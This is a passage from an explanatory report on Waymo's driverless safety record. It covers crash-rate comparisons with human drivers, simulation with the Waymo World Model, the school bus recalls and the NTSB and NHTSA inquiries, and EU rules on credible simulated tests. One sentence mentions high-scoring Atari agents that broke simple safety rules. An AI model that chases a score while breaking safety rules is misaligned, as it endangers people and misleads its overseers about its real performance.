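| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
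| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected from the benchmark, a 95% reduction. This implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is 85% below the benchmark, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

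The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes include those in which a human driver hit the Waymo car from behind, which better software can only partly prevent.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, though it publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. Some remaining errors probably make Waymo look worse than it is. People don't report every crash to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries. Other errors could favour Waymo. It counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and some reports may be missing when it publishes the data. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it isn't adjusted for the time of day.

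An insurance study over 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent models. The better safety equipment in newer cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver in these areas is therefore strong. The comparison doesn't cover freeways or snow, so we can infer little about injury risk there. It also doesn't show how much simulation contributed, since Waymo could have a good crash record even with a mediocre simulator because it also relies on years of real driving, several kinds of sensor, and remote staff who help the cars on request.

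### What Waymo simulates

Waymo (2026) describes simulation as one of three pillars of its approach to safety and reports billions of simulated miles. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator that generates detailed camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser light). The simulator is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes.

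Engineers can change a scene by altering the car's path, moving other road users, or describing new weather in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo argues that the model works better than Gaussian splatting when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, because splatting can't render what the cameras did not record.

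Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so the model can produce events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This helps with hazards that importance sampling would miss. But how often an elephant appears on the road is unknown, and there is no real recording to compare with the simulated one. The announcement gives no figures for how well the model's results match real driving, so it shows what Waymo can simulate but not how accurately.

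Waymo researchers also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a sensible way to study events too rare to wait for, but the sample contains only crashes that people had. A driverless car might avoid all of those and still cause others in situations that people handle easily.

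### Stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. In US states such as Texas, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars slowed or stopped for the bus but then set off too early. Waymo had designed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and afterwards the software sometimes classified a waiting car as obstructing the bus.

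Waymo found the first known case by monitoring its fleet. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix in every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The crash comparison includes none of these events because nobody was hit. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and still break a traffic rule repeatedly, much as high-scoring Atari agents broke simple safety rules.

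The recall report mentions that Waymo validated the correction but doesn't describe how, and it doesn't mention simulation. It is therefore unknown whether Waymo had simulated such encounters before the August release, or whether its simulator would have reproduced the fault, so the case isn't evidence that simulation missed the fault.

The school bus case shows how quickly a large fleet can reveal a fairly common fault. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, it estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week and inferred that earlier, similar incidents were likely. At that pace, the 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November amount to one per 1.2 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, 3.6 million miles without a citation, or less than two weeks of driving, would be enough to show that the rate had fallen. But collecting this evidence requires driving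 the new software past real school buses.

A school district police official in Austin, Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that violations continued after the correction and that Waymo had refused to pause its service while children were travelling to and from school. The district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

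A later case had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

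A simulation of the driving software alone would not reproduce this failure, because a person's wrong answer was part of the control loop. To reproduce it, testers would also have to simulate the assistants, with realistic mistakes and delays.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replies in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if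 someone records it.

Another recall shows why it matters which version of a hazard testers simulate. Waymo's February announcement included a simulated scene of a flooded suburban street. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. A car that handles one of these floods well may not handle the other. Here too, the fault is not evidence that a simulated test missed it.

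### When regulators accept simulated tests

In the US, NHTSA relies largely on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and does not approve driving software before release. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle first. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulated tests as part of their evidence, but must show that the simulation is credible. UN guidelines on validating automated driving take the same approach, though they are not binding in themselves.

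Both documents judge credibility by five properties:

- what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces real data
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
- what training and experience its users need
- whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

The manufacturer has to document its assumptions and software versions, check the code for errors, compare simulated results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. These requirements would have exposed some of the problems in the smaller experiments. For instance, comparing simulated results with physical tests would probably have revealed that robots in Habitat slid along walls.

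A manufacturer can compare simulated braking distances or sensor readings with those from hundreds of physical tests, but it has few real crashes to compare with simulated ones. A simulator can be accurate in every comparison the manufacturer can make and still miss the failures that matter most. Approval therefore also depends on judgement about whether the comparisons cover the likely causes of a crash.

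### Testbed results and road crash rates

No published study appears to link results from Atari or Duckietown to crash rates on public roads. Buitenweg's tests went no further than a model track, and Osiński and colleagues' real-world drives were far too short to estimate a crash rate.

A study of whether testbed results predict crash rates would need several driving systems with both a testbed result and a reliable crash rate. Commercial systems depend on sensors and computers that a Duckiebot can't carry, so researchers would have to test a reduced version, which might fail in different ways. Very few companies have driven enough miles without a human driver to measure even their injury rate. With four companies, a testbed with no predictive value would still rank them correctly by chance one time in 24.
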